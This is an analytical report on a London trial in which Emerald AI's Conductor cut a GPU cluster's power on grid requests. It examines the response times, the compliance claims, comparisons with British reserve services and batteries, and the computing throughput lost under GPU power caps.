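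In batch inference, a model works through a stack of inputs while nobody waits for the results, for example summarising 100,000 archived contracts overnight. Software can slow or delay such a job about as easily as it can fine-tuning. In live inference, a user is waiting for a reply. Sivaram told Volts that software can't slow or pause these jobs, because the reply has to arrive within a time limit. The shortest limit he described to Cleaning Up was for a virtual world that a model generates as the user walks through it. At 40 frames a second, each frame has to be ready within 25 milliseconds.

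No account of the London trial describes live user traffic, and the cluster was out of production, so it can't have handled any from Nebius's customers. Emerald AI makes live inference flexible by sending queries to another city, which it tried in the United States with queries from a test program.

National Grid's press release says that critical workloads "continued to run as normal", but *Blowing Off Steam*, NVIDIA's blog post about the trial, more exactly calls them "simulated high-priority AI workloads". They were fine-tuning jobs, possibly with some batch inference, that were labelled high-priority and ran at or near their usual speed. The partners also said that Conductor preserved service-level agreements. The trial had no customers, so these were performance limits that the trial team had set for itself, and no one could have claimed compensation if a job had missed them.

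That result still matters to a cloud company whose customers do a lot of fine-tuning. It means Conductor can tell jobs apart by their labels and keep most of the slowdown away from the important ones. But when National Grid announced its partnership with Emerald AI, it promised the demonstration would adjust a "wide variety of AI workload types", and the published list of workloads is narrower.

The list also omits the largest training jobs. Sivaram told Volts that training runs for new frontier models are probably the least suited to Conductor, because they synchronise huge numbers of GPUs, often across several data centres. He would rather not work on them for now. Fine-tuning small and medium-sized models is among the most flexible work in an AI data centre.

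Some large sites will have much less work that they can delay. Steve Smith told Cleaning Up that the British network is typically under most strain between 4 and 7 pm in winter, when many people are asking chatbots questions. A data centre that mainly answers those questions could not delay them until midnight. It would have to send them elsewhere, use batteries or generators, or let its users wait.

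## How far and how fast the cluster's power fell

Conductor cut the London cluster's power by 30% within 40 seconds and by 40% in about a minute, and held a 10% cut for more than ten hours. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius describe six kinds of test. The reductions in kilowatts below assume the cluster started at its full load of 130 kW.

| Test | What the grid side asked for | Size of the cut | Published result |
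|---|---|---|---|
| Football surge | Lower power as national demand rises, following the record of a real match | Not stated | Power fell as demand rose |
| Outage of 9 August 2019 | An immediate cut without notice | 30% (39 kW) | Reached within 40 seconds |
| Surprise 40% cut | A cut without notice | 40% (52 kW) | Reached in about a minute |
| Long cuts | A lower level for 2 to 10 hours | 10–40% (13–52 kW) | Held for the full time |
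| Live requests | Four unannounced events in ten hours | Not stated | All met; the two immediate cuts took roughly 30–40 and 60–70 seconds |
| Carbon signal | A new power level every five minutes | Not stated | Followed at each update |

### The football surge

British grid engineers use the term "TV pickup" for the surge in electricity demand when millions of viewers put the kettle on at the same moment. The partners used the demand curves from England's match against Germany at the Euro 2020 football championship, played in June 2021. Conductor lowered the cluster's power as the recorded demand rose.

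That match had no penalty shootout, although the partners write that the surge followed one. England won 2–0, as the news site nen.press reported. The partners may have been thinking of the 1990 World Cup semi-final between England and West Germany, which did end in a shootout. Demand jumped by 2,800 MW on that occasion, which NESO still listed as the record before the 2026 World Cup. The mistake doesn't affect the test, because the cluster followed the demand curve whatever the cause of the surge. But the partners' figure of nearly 1 GW matches only the first of the two surges NESO reports, which were about 1 GW at half-time and about 1.6 GW after full-time.

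Grid engineers usually know that such a surge is coming. On the day of the match, National Grid ESO (2021), NESO's predecessor, forecast a half-time jump of 900 MW. The control room normally meets these surges with pumped storage, hydroelectric stations that release water from an upper reservoir at short notice, and now also uses batteries. At the Euro 2024 final, demand rose by 1,300 MW at half-time, and hydropower supplied 700 MW of that and batteries 300 MW, according to Current News' *Energy demand saw rapid 1300MW pick up during Euro 2024 football final*. A data centre helping to meet these surges would have to follow a curve over several minutes, at a time known in advance, which takes steady control more than speed.

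A 40% cut by the London cluster is 52 kW, the power drawn by about 17 kettles of 3 kW each, although the partners describe the cluster as "effectively neutralising the net load increase on the local substation". Offsetting 1 GW would take about 19,000 such clusters, with about 1.8 million GPUs and a normal load of 2.5 GW. Offsetting the surge after the match would have taken 4 GW of data centres.

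National Grid expects more than 6 GW of data centres on Britain's grid by 2030. A 40% cut from 6 GW would be 2.4 GW, which fits the partners' estimate that flexible sites could return more than 2 GW. To return that much, nearly all of them would have to be running close to full load beforehand and be able to cut power as deeply as the London cluster did.

### The emergency cuts

NGET and EPRI modelled one surprise request on the power cut of 9 August 2019, when lightning and a series of power station failures left about a million customers without electricity. The cluster had to respond at once and shed 30% of its power within 40 seconds, an average of almost 1 kW per second. In a separate test, it shed 40% in about a minute, a slightly slower average rate.

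Other accounts give shorter times for the 30% cut. National Grid's press release gives "roughly 30 seconds", and NVIDIA's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* gives "within 30 seconds". A later National Grid web page returns to under 40 seconds. Forty seconds is the safer figure because the partners and Williams and colleagues both use it in their technical accounts. NVIDIA also describes a cut of up to 40% "in under a minute", but the technical accounts give about a minute for the full 40%.

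NGET and EPRI sent four live requests through the portal within ten hours. Emerald AI did not know in advance when they would come, how large they would be or how long they would last. Two required an immediate cut, and two lasted several hours. The technical accounts differ on how long the immediate cuts took. The partners' report gives under 30 seconds and 70 seconds, while Williams and colleagues give under 40 seconds and one minute.

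More cautious rounding can't explain both changes, because one time went up and the other came down. Neither account defines when timing started or stopped, so the two may have measured different intervals. Timing could have started when NGET submitted the request or when power began to fall. It could have stopped when the cluster came close to its target or when it settled there, which can be several seconds later. The fast cuts therefore took somewhere between 30 and 70 seconds.

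The evidence for fast response may also come from fewer events than the table suggests, possibly only two. Emerald AI's slides show only two requests with neither notice nor ramp time. If those were the only two, the outage replay and the surprise 40% cut could be the same events as the two immediate live cuts, and the times match well. The partners present them under separate headings and call the 40% cut a separate test from the outage replay, but they don't state whether either was part of the live sequence.

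### Long cuts and the carbon signal

For the long tests, the partners asked for cuts of 10–40% lasting two to ten hours. The longest example they chart is a 10% cut held for over ten hours, which represents the "doldrums", a spell of little wind. They don't describe a 40% cut that lasted ten hours.

The partners point out that grid batteries typically discharge for two to four hours. Replacing the cluster for the whole ten hours would therefore take between two and a half and five 13 kW batteries. The cluster has an advantage over batteries because it doesn't run out of stored energy. It builds up a backlog of postponed jobs instead, so how long it can keep its power down depends on how long the jobs' owners will wait.

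In the carbon test, Conductor adjusted the cluster's power every five minutes, lowering it if British electricity had become dirtier and raising it if it had become cleaner. Conductor can cut power by 30% in 40 seconds, so the test provides little evidence of its speed. The test was useful because it required Conductor to move power repeatedly in both directions while jobs started and finished. The partners give neither a tracking error nor an estimate of the emissions avoided.

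### Twenty-two events or two hundred

The 200 "events" in National Grid's and NVIDIA's accounts are the power targets within the 22 dispatch events, an average of at least nine per dispatch event. Williams and colleagues describe the total in their results as "power targets and ramp constraints", so some of the 200 may be limits on how quickly power could change rather than levels the cluster had to reach.

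Many of the targets probably came from a few tests. A signal that changes every five minutes sets 12 targets an hour, so 17 hours of carbon tracking alone would produce just over 200. The partners don't give the length of the carbon-tracking test or a breakdown of the targets.

The count matters because it determines how much confidence a perfect record deserves. Suppose that every event has the same probability *p* of failure and that one event has no influence on the next. The probability of 22 successes in a row is then

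(1 − *p*)²².

By the usual 95% standard, 22 successes without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 13%, but are compatible with one failure in ten. With 200 independent events, the limit would be about 1.5%. Targets within one event are far from independent, because a cluster that has just reached 97.5 kW on its way down to 91 kW is very likely to reach 91 kW too.

Even the 13% figure may be too optimistic, because all 22 events took place on one cluster in one week with the same short list of jobs. A planner who wants to rely on such a system instead of building a transmission line needs it to fail much less often than one time in ten. Showing that it does would require many more events at more sites.

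### What the meters could detect

Nebius's rack meters, which reported every 20 seconds or every minute, were too slow to time the fastest cuts precisely.

Suppose a request arrives at zero seconds and a rack meter reports at 5, 25 and 45 seconds. If the cluster reaches its target after 32 seconds, the reading at 25 seconds is still too high and the one at 45 seconds is on target. From the meter alone, an engineer could tell only that the cluster reached its target between 25 and 45 seconds. A meter that reports once a minute might give only one high reading before the cut and one low reading after it.

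The figure of 30 or 40 seconds for the fall in power depends on GPU readings, taken every few seconds, and on Emerald AI's model of rack power. The GPU readings are good evidence that power fell quickly, because the GPUs use most of the electricity and Conductor acts on them directly. The rack meters can independently confirm that the whole cluster's power had fallen within about a minute, but not whether it took 30 seconds or 40.

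The meters are much better evidence for the long cuts. Over ten hours, a 20-second interval gives 1,800 readings and a one-minute interval gives 600, which would reveal any sustained drift from the target. The partners don't specify whether each reading was a snapshot or an average over the interval, and either kind could miss a spike of a few seconds.

### What "100% compliance" leaves open

The partners report "100% compliance" with all the power targets and ramp rates. Neither they nor Williams and colleagues state how close to a target the cluster's power had to be to comply, or how far it strayed on average or at worst. They must have allowed some margin, because a cluster can't stay at exactly 91 kW while jobs start and stop. Perfect compliance would be impressive if the margin was 1% of full load, but unremarkable if it was 10%.

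British grid contracts set a margin for Quick Reserve, a service in which the system operator pays for a rapid change in power on instruction. According to NESO's *Quick Reserve (Phase 2) Guidance Document* (2026), a provider incurs a penalty if it delivers less than 95% or more than 120% of what it promised. For the 39 kW cut in London, avoiding a penalty would mean reducing power by about 37 to 47 kW, which would leave the cluster drawing roughly 83 to 93 kW.

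This rule would be harder to meet with shallow cuts. A 10% cut is 13 kW, and 95% of that is 12.35 kW, so the cluster could exceed its 117 kW target by only 0.65 kW, or half a percent of its full load. By the earlier estimate, a typical job starting or finishing on 96 GPUs changes the power by about 4 kW. A cluster could appear to follow a 10% target perfectly on a chart and still break the rule for a few seconds each time a job began. A larger site with thousands of small jobs would have less trouble because each job would make up a smaller share of the load.

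NESO also requires Quick Reserve providers to record their power once per second. NESO's *Slow Reserve* requires a reading every 15 seconds for the slower service, which allows 15 minutes for full delivery. Nebius's rack meters took readings every 20 seconds, so they would not have qualified for either service. A data centre could install faster meters without much difficulty, but the London records can't show whether the cluster would have passed.

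The baseline requirement is harder to meet. Quick Reserve providers have to tell NESO an hour ahead how much power they expect to use, and NESO judges the change from that forecast, so an error in the forecast counts as an error in delivery. The London scheduler kept the cluster full at all times, which made its normal power fairly easy to predict. Power use is harder to predict at a commercial site, where customers come and go.

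### The comparison with batteries

The partners say the 30% cut showed "a reflex speed comparable to industrial battery storage". Whether that comparison is fair depends on what the battery is used for.

Britain's grid runs on alternating current at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). When generation falls short of demand, generators slow down and the frequency drops. NESO buys two services to deal with this, frequency response and reserve. Frequency response acts first, through equipment that detects the change and reacts automatically. Reserve follows when the control room instructs a provider to generate more or use less power, and it takes over from frequency response so that the frequency can return to normal.

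The fastest response services are Dynamic Containment, which deals with sudden failures, and Dynamic Moderation, which deals with volatile periods. According to NESO's *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)*, both require full delivery within one second, while Dynamic Regulation, which makes small continuous corrections, allows ten seconds. NESO's *Static Firm Frequency Response (SFFR)* describes a simpler service with a fixed trigger. When the frequency falls to 49.7 Hz, the provider must deliver its full amount within 30 seconds and sustain it until 30 minutes after the trigger.

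| NESO service | What sets it off | Time allowed for full delivery | London's fast cuts (30–70 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Containment | Change in frequency | 1 second | Too slow |
| Dynamic Moderation | Change in frequency | 1 second | Too slow |
| Dynamic Regulation | Change in frequency | 10 seconds | Too slow |
| Static response | Frequency of 49.7 Hz | 30 seconds | In time only by the shortest published figure |
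| Quick Reserve | Instruction from NESO | 1 minute | 30% cut in time, 40% cut borderline |
| Slow Reserve | Instruction from NESO | 15 minutes | In time |

The London cluster was at least 30 times too slow for services that require a response within one second, which batteries can provide. Whether it was fast enough for static response depends on which of the partners' figures for one of the live cuts is right, "under 30 seconds" or the later "under 40". NESO's *Static FFR Service Terms* (2026) also require a relay, a switch that reacts to the frequency by itself, whereas the London cuts began with a message through a web portal. The terms are about as strict as those for Quick Reserve. A provider receives full payment only if it delivers at least 95% of what it promised, and receives nothing if it delivers less than 75%.

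Quick Reserve is the best match for what the cluster did. The analyst firm Modo Energy (2024) expected only batteries and pumped storage to meet its one-minute limit. Based on the published times, a GPU cluster could also meet it with a 30% power cut. A 40% cut would be risky, because a site that needed 70 seconds would miss the deadline, but the operator could offer a smaller reduction. NESO lists TV pickups among the uses of Quick Reserve, so the football replay simulated a situation that the existing service already covers.

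All of these reserve services, and static response, have a minimum size of 1 MW. The London cluster could offer 39 kW by cutting its power 30%, so it would need to combine with 25 similar clusters to take part. The minimum is no obstacle for a commercial data centre, since any site that normally uses more than about 3.4 MW could offer 1 MW with the same percentage cut.

The cluster would respond faster than Slow Reserve requires, but it would compete there mainly with gas engines rather than batteries. Gas won 75% of the 1,800 MW that NESO bought in the first auction, on 31 March 2026, according to Modo Energy's *Slow Reserve day one* (2026).

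Williams and colleagues make a narrower comparison than the partners did three months earlier. They compare the speed of the 30% cut to that of "some reserve, emergency demand response, and other fast grid support programs", and leave out batteries. This fits NESO's rules much better, because the cluster is comparable to a battery that provides reserve but not to one that provides the fastest frequency response.

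### Would it have helped in 2019?

The outage that NGET and EPRI replayed is a more concrete test because the system operator published its timing almost second by second. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 16:52:33. The times below are counted from the strike and come from National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

| Time after the strike | What happened |
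|---|---|
| About 1 second | Britain had lost 1,481 MW of generation |
| 11 seconds | Automatic response had supplied at least 650 MW |
| 25 seconds | The frequency stopped falling, at 49.1 Hz |
| 45 seconds | The frequency had recovered to 49.2 Hz |
| 58 seconds | A gas turbine at Little Barford power station failed, with the loss of another 210 MW |
| 76 seconds | The frequency reached 48.8 Hz, and automatic equipment disconnected 931 MW of customers |
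| 85 seconds | A second turbine at Little Barford stopped, with the loss of 187 MW |
| 4 minutes 42 seconds | The frequency returned to 50 Hz |

The operator had prepared for the loss of 1,000 MW, the largest single source on the system at the time, but the system lost nearly 1,500 MW in the first second. Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 MW, a steam turbine at Little Barford lost 244 MW, and the operator estimated that small generators on local networks lost another 500 MW.

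The partners write that Hornsea and Little Barford shed 1.38 GW "within seconds", but that total includes two gas turbines that stopped 58 and 85 seconds after the strike. The two plants together lost 981 MW in the first second. The partners also say that about 5% of the national load was disconnected. The emergency equipment should have cut off that share, but the network companies reported 3.2%.

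The slower sequence matters for judging the London result because it leaves more time for a cluster that needs 40 seconds to cut its power. Such a cluster could not have helped to stop the first fall in frequency. Automatic response, including the 472 MW of batteries that the operator used that day, stopped that fall in 25 seconds. But if the cluster had started cutting power at the moment of the strike, it would have finished 18 seconds before the gas turbine failed and 36 seconds before customers lost their supply.

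The operator had no automatic response left when that turbine failed, removing 210 MW. Replacing that power through 30% cuts would take data centres drawing 700 MW in total, or about 5,400 clusters like the one in London. If those cuts had already been in place, the frequency might have stayed above 48.8 Hz, though the partners did not simulate this. Some generators and customers also disconnected themselves unexpectedly when the frequency reached 49 Hz, which the operator modelled as a further loss of 200 MW.

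The signal would also have had to come quickly. The operator began to instruct one of its reserve services at about 16:53, some 27 seconds after the strike. If data centres had been instructed then and had taken 40 seconds to reduce their power, they would have finished nine seconds before the disconnection. If they had taken 70 seconds, they would have finished 21 seconds after it. An automatic trigger at 49.7 Hz would have acted earlier, since the frequency passed that level well before it reached its low of 49.1 Hz. The London trial used neither NESO's instructions nor a frequency trigger.

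Batteries have also done more of this work since 2019. Dynamic Containment went live in October 2020 (Lempriere, *UK's latest frequency regulation grid service launched*). A battery in that service must reach full power within a second but needs only enough stored energy for 15 minutes. A data centre that cuts its power use within a minute and keeps it low for hours could take over before the battery is empty.

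## What the power cuts cost in computing work

The only published figure for lost work in the London trial comes from a ten-hour test. When the cluster used 10% less power, the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of normal throughput, according to Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius. Over ten hours, a 1.2% loss puts a job about seven minutes behind on average.

The lower-priority jobs supplied most of the power reduction, but neither the partners nor Williams and colleagues say in the text of their papers how much computing work those jobs lost. The text of the papers also gives no such figure for any job during the 30% and 40% cuts.

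The 98.8% is also hard to reconcile with Sivaram's recollection that 12 of about 13 high-priority jobs kept their full speed and one fell to about 96%. A plain average of those numbers is 99.7%. The average would be 98.8% only if the slowed job had fallen to about 84%, or if it had used about 30% of the GPUs running high-priority jobs and the average was weighted by GPU. The partners don't explain how they averaged the jobs. The overall loss is small either way, but nearly all of it could have fallen on one customer.

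### Slowed, postponed and lost work

A power cut can slow a running job, delay a job's start, or reduce the total work the cluster ever does. The 98.8% figure measures only the slowdown among the best-protected jobs.

If a job that needs ten hours at full speed runs at 80% throughout a ten-hour event, it completes eight hours' worth of work, then finishes the rest at full speed, two hours late. If the scheduler instead holds the job until midnight and then runs it at full speed, its throughput while running is 100%, but its owner may wait much longer for the result. An operator who reports only the throughput of running jobs can therefore improve the figure by postponing jobs instead of slowing them.

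A cluster can catch up on work delayed by an event if some of its GPUs are normally idle. Suppose an event delays 100 GPU-hours of work on a cluster of 96 GPUs. If a tenth of the GPUs are usually idle, the cluster can catch up in a little over ten hours. If every GPU is always busy, running a postponed job at night delays another job, and the backlog of 100 GPU-hours remains until customers withdraw jobs or the operator buys more GPUs.

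The London cluster was always full, so it had no idle GPUs to make up work lost during power cuts. Conductor moved flexible work to off-peak hours, but this avoids a loss only at a site where some GPUs would otherwise be idle at night.

Operators of large clusters try hard to keep their GPUs busy. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a Meta data centre with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. They call electricity costs secondary because buildings and chips cost far more, and a shortage of computing capacity costs more still.

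### Measuring how much throughput a job loses

How much work the slowed jobs lost during the London power cuts depends on how throughput changes as a GPU's power falls. Emerald AI later measured this under controlled conditions. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 training runs on NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which are one generation older than the GPUs in London and have a maximum power of 700 W. All five authors work for Emerald AI, and Colangelo also led the Phoenix paper.

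The team trained four publicly available models on 8, 16 or 32 GPUs. Some runs were pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general text, and the others were fine-tuning. Each run lasted 30 minutes under a single power cap. On 8 GPUs, the team tested caps from 200 W to 700 W in steps of 100 W. On the larger clusters, it tested at most four caps: 200, 500, 600 and 700 W. The runs form 25 groups, and the runs in each group share the same job and settings but have different caps.

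For each group, the team calculated a Power Flexibility Index (PFI):

PFI = average over the caps of (percentage of power saved ÷ percentage of throughput lost).

If one cap reduces a job's power by 20% and its throughput by 10%, the ratio of power saved to throughput lost is 2. If a deeper cap reduces power by 50% and throughput by 40%, the ratio is 1.25, and the job's index over the two caps is about 1.6. An index of 1 means throughput falls in proportion to power. A higher index means the job loses less throughput for the same power saving.

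All 25 groups scored above 1, ranging from 1.10 to 2.67. The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many specialised sub-networks, so gpt-oss-20b, for example, uses about 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters per token. These models had a median of 1.43 in pretraining and 2.10 in fine-tuning.

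Dividing a power cut by the index gives a rough estimate of the lost throughput. At the median index values, a 30% cut in GPU power lowers throughput by about 24% for a dense model and 14% for fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model. The table applies the same arithmetic to individual models.

| Model | Type | Task | GPUs | PFI | Estimated throughput loss for a 30% cut in GPU power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
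| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | Pretraining | 8 | 1.17–1.26 | 24–26% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | Fine-tuning | 8 | 1.22–1.27 | 24–25% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | Fine-tuning | 16 | 1.10 | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | Pretraining | 32 | 1.23–1.30 | 23–24% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | Fine-tuning | 16 | 1.52 | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | Pretraining | 8 | 1.24–1.57 | 19–24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | Pretraining | 8 | 1.36–1.52 | 20–22% |
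| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | Fine-tuning | 8 | 1.79–2.67 | 11–17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | Fine-tuning | 8 | 2.00 | 15% |

An operator needs to know more than which model a job uses, because the index also depends on how the job is configured. Gpt-oss-20b's index ranged from 1.24 to 1.57 in pretraining, depending on how the software spread the model's sub-networks over the GPUs and whether it compiled the code in advance. In fine-tuning, the index rose from 1.79 to 2.67 when the team doubled the length of the training texts. The evidence for the categories is also limited, with only four groups for mixture-of-experts fine-tuning. The team could statistically distinguish these groups from the dense models, but couldn't distinguish mixture-of-experts pretraining from either of the other two categories.

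### Why memory-bound jobs lose less

A GPU does arithmetic and fetches data from its memory at the same time, and the slower of the two determines how long the work takes. A power cap mainly slows the arithmetic. Colangelo and colleagues found that under a cap, the H200 lowers the clock speed of its processing units and leaves the memory clock essentially unchanged. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports the same for the H100 and H200, whose memory clocks stayed fixed at every cap from 200 to 700 W.

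In a training step, fetching the data might take 100 milliseconds while the arithmetic, done at the same time, takes 60. If a power cap slows the processor clock by 20%, the arithmetic takes 75 milliseconds, but the step still takes 100, so the job loses no throughput. If the arithmetic took 100 milliseconds and the fetching 60, the same cap would lengthen the step to 125 milliseconds and reduce throughput by 20%. Engineers call a job memory-bound when fetching data limits its speed and compute-bound when arithmetic does.

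Whether computation or memory limits a job's speed depends on how many calculations the job does per byte it fetches. On the H200, the dividing line is about 206 calculations per byte, according to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026). In the H200 training runs, the mixture-of-experts jobs used the memory more heavily than the dense ones, which fits their higher index.

A large enough power cut slows memory-bound work too. If the clock in the memory-bound example falls by half, the arithmetic takes 120 milliseconds and becomes the bottleneck. A low enough power cap can also reduce memory bandwidth. On the GB200, a Blackwell chip, Ardestani and colleagues found that bandwidth stayed constant as they lowered the power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 W, but was 15% lower at 800 W.

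A high index can also mean that a job is inefficient, since a processor that spends much of its time waiting loses less work when its power is cut. In the H200 study, mixture-of-experts pretraining and fine-tuning ran on different training software. Some of the gap between their median indexes, 1.43 for pretraining and 2.10 for fine-tuning, may therefore come from the software, and it could shrink if engineers tuned the fine-tuning code to keep the processors busier.

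### Why deeper cuts cost more

The index is an average over power caps of very different depths, so it may not reflect the effect of any one cap. When Colangelo and colleagues tested this by recalculating the 8-GPU results without the 300 and 400 W caps, the index for one Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuning job rose from 1.22 to 1.37.

The ratios at the two remaining caps, 300 and 400 W, can be estimated from those two averages. Five ratios that average 1.22 add up to 6.10, and the three at 200, 500 and 600 W average 1.37 and add up to 4.11. That leaves 1.99 for the other two, or about 1 each, so at those caps this job lost throughput about as fast as it saved power. A 30% power cut, which would take a 700 W GPU to 490 W, probably reduces the job's throughput by less than the 25% that the index suggests, while a 50% cut reduces it by more than the index suggests.

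Independent measurements show the same curve. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from the university computing centre in Erlangen, Germany, gives the training speed of Llama 3 8B, which also ran in London. The table shows the results for pretraining on H200 GPUs. Its last column uses the power cap instead of measured power, so it only approximates the ratios in Emerald AI's index.

| Power cap | Tokens per second per GPU | Reduction in the cap | Throughput lost | Ratio |
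|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 34,107 | – | – | – |
| 600 W | 31,587 | 14% | 7% | 1.9 |
| 400 W | 22,286 | 43% | 35% | 1.2 |
| 200 W | 8,915 | 71% | 74% | 0.97 |

The Erlangen results also show that such numbers carry over poorly from one chip to another. The H100 and H200 differ mainly in their memory, yet in the same job a 400 W cap reduced the H100's throughput by only 18%, about half the H200's loss. But Emerald AI's team ran six matched jobs on both chips and found a median difference of only 3.5% in the index. The disagreement may be because the two studies ran different jobs and the Erlangen team used the largest batch that each chip could handle reliably.

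### Applying the index to the London cuts

The index covers only GPU power, but National Grid's requests applied to the whole cluster. In the invented cluster, where GPUs draw 100 kW of the 130 kW, a 30% cut in total power requires a 39% cut in GPU power. If every job shared the cut equally, the medians would give the following losses.

| Cut in cluster power | Cut in GPU power | Dense models (1.27) | Mixture-of-experts pretraining (1.43) | Mixture-of-experts fine-tuning (2.10) |
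|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| 30% | 39% | 31% | 27% | 19% |
| 40% | 52% | 41% | 36% | 25% |

Conductor protected high-priority jobs in London, so the other jobs took a larger share of the cuts. If high-priority jobs used half of the GPU power during the ten-hour test, the others would have had to cut 13 kW of their 50 kW, or 26%. A cut of that size would reduce the throughput of dense models by about 20%. The high-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of normal throughput, but the cluster as a whole would have run at about 89% and lost about 100 GPU-hours of work.

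With the same split, a 30% cut would take 39 kW of the flexible jobs' 50 kW. Their GPUs would have to average about 230 W each, so Conductor would probably need to pause many of the jobs. If the flexible jobs' throughput fell in proportion to their power, the cluster would lose 39% of its work. It would lose 31% if all the jobs were dense models sharing the cut, so protecting the priority jobs would add 8 percentage points to the loss.

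Emerald AI's team has simulated a controller that chooses jobs by their flexibility and ignores their priority. The team drew 500 random mixes of 100 jobs and cut each mix's total GPU power by up to 40%. At a 30% cut, in a mix resembling a production cluster, the controller preserved about 1,500 more tokens per second per job than one that cut every job in proportion to its power. This closed 63% of the gap between proportional cuts and a perfect allocation.

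The controller estimated each job's index from its memory activity, so it didn't need to test the job under several power caps. The estimate works mainly because memory activity indicates the type of job. The team found no correlation between memory activity and the index among dense models alone.

Its measure of success, total tokens per second, is also open to question. Training a large model takes more power per token than training a small one, so a controller that counts every token equally cuts power more to the large models. A customer training a 70-billion-parameter model would not regard its tokens as interchangeable with those of a 20-billion-parameter model, and a customer with an urgent job would not accept a slowdown because the job was memory-bound. The simulation also used the same power and throughput curves that the team had used to calculate the index, and the team has not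 yet tested the method on a working scheduler.

### Full-parameter training and Blackwell chips

The H200 study differed from the London trial in two ways that suggest London's losses may have been larger than the favourable rows of the first table indicate.

The H200 runs used low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small addition to the model. But in London, GPT OSS 20B ran with full-parameter fine-tuning, which updates the whole model, as pretraining does. The pretraining index of 1.24 to 1.57 may therefore be a better guide than the fine-tuning index of 1.79 to 2.67. For a 30% cut in GPU power, that would mean a loss of 19–24% instead of 11–17%.

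The other is the chip. In *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles*, Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues (2025) report NVIDIA's own measurements on the B200, a Blackwell chip rated at 1,000 W. Lowering only the processor clock reduced performance by 10% and saved 5% of the data centre's power. This ratio of power saved to performance lost, 0.5, is low partly because the total includes other equipment, whose power didn't change. But if GPUs used 100 kW of every 130 kW, as in the invented cluster, a 5% saving overall would be 6.5% of GPU power, for a ratio of about 0.65, whereas every H200 job in Emerald AI's study had a ratio above 1.

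NVIDIA's engineers explain that the B200 already runs at an efficient combination of voltage and clock speed, so slowing it down saves little power. They saved more on the older H100, where tuned settings with no limit on performance loss cut power by 18–36% and performance by 3–16%.

If London's B300s behave like the B200, slowing them may have reduced their computing work by more than the H200 figures indicate. The B200 result doesn't show how much more, because it covers a saving of 5%, much smaller than the London cuts.

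For small reductions, Blackwell operators can lose less computing work by using NVIDIA's "power profiles", which also reduce power in parts of the chip that a job hardly uses, such as its internal connections and its links to other GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Optimize Data Center Efficiency for AI and HPC Workloads with Power Profiles*, changing the clock alone is still the most common way to save power.

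| Job on the B200, with a power profile | Performance lost | Data centre power saved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 9% |

On these figures, a profile could achieve roughly the 10% power reduction in London's ten-hour test, with a loss of 2–3% spread over all jobs. It couldn't achieve a 30% cut, and it would work less well for a surprise request because some settings, such as the memory clock, can't change while a job is running. The London accounts don't mention profiles.

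A site that already runs its chips at an efficient power level has less room to cut power for the grid without slowing its computing work much. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that Meta would get the most work from a fixed supply of electricity by limiting each GB200 to 80% of its maximum power, or 960 W, and installing more of them. Any cut the grid requested would then start from 960 W instead of 1,200 W. A further cut of only 17% would bring each chip to 800 W, where the team found memory bandwidth already 15% lower.

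*Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) measured the B300's power use but did not test any caps. Training one image-recognition model, ViT-Large, used 92% of the chip's 1,100 W. Training another, ResNet-50, used only 46%, or about 510 W, probably because it consists of many small operations that leave the chip idle between them. A cap of 635 W, the average in the hypothetical 30% cut, would slow the ViT-Large job but not affect the ResNet-50 job, so other jobs would have to make up the difference. The London cluster's high power per GPU suggests that most of its jobs were closer to ViT-Large in power use.

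### Inference and the sudden drop

Throughput can fall suddenly when a power cap drops below what a job needs. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a fall on two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition cards. These cards are from the same generation as London's B300s but are much smaller, with a maximum of 600 W and a different type of memory.

The team used a 27-billion-parameter model to solve mathematical problems one at a time. The cards produced about 48 tokens per second at caps of 600, 500 and 400 W. Each card drew only about 420 W when no cap limited it, so the 600 and 500 W caps had no effect, and the 400 W cap saved a little power without reducing throughput. The 300 W cap cut power by about 29% but throughput by 68%, and each token took two and a half times as much energy as at 400 W.

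The same 300 W cap had a much smaller effect when the cards answered four requests a second in parallel. Throughput fell by less than power, and energy per token was slightly lower than at 400 W. A controller fitted only to data from parallel requests would badly underestimate the cap's effect on a single user. The result comes from one server and one model, so it doesn't establish at what power cap the drop would occur on a B300.

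Part of the explanation is how a language model answers a question. It first processes the whole prompt at once, in a step called prefill, which is limited by how fast the chip can compute. It then produces the answer one token at a time, in a step called decode, which is usually limited by how fast the chip can move data to and from memory. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *PowerSlider* that on the older A100 chip, with 128 or fewer requests in a batch, throughput hardly changed until the clock fell below about 810 MHz, or 57% of its maximum. Below that, the processor could no longer keep the memory busy. With 256 or more requests in a batch, almost any reduction in clock speed reduced throughput.

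Live inference has a time limit for each reply, so the rate at which a cluster produces tokens doesn't fully measure the work lost to a power cut. Li and colleagues therefore measured "goodput", which counts only the requests that the system answers in time.

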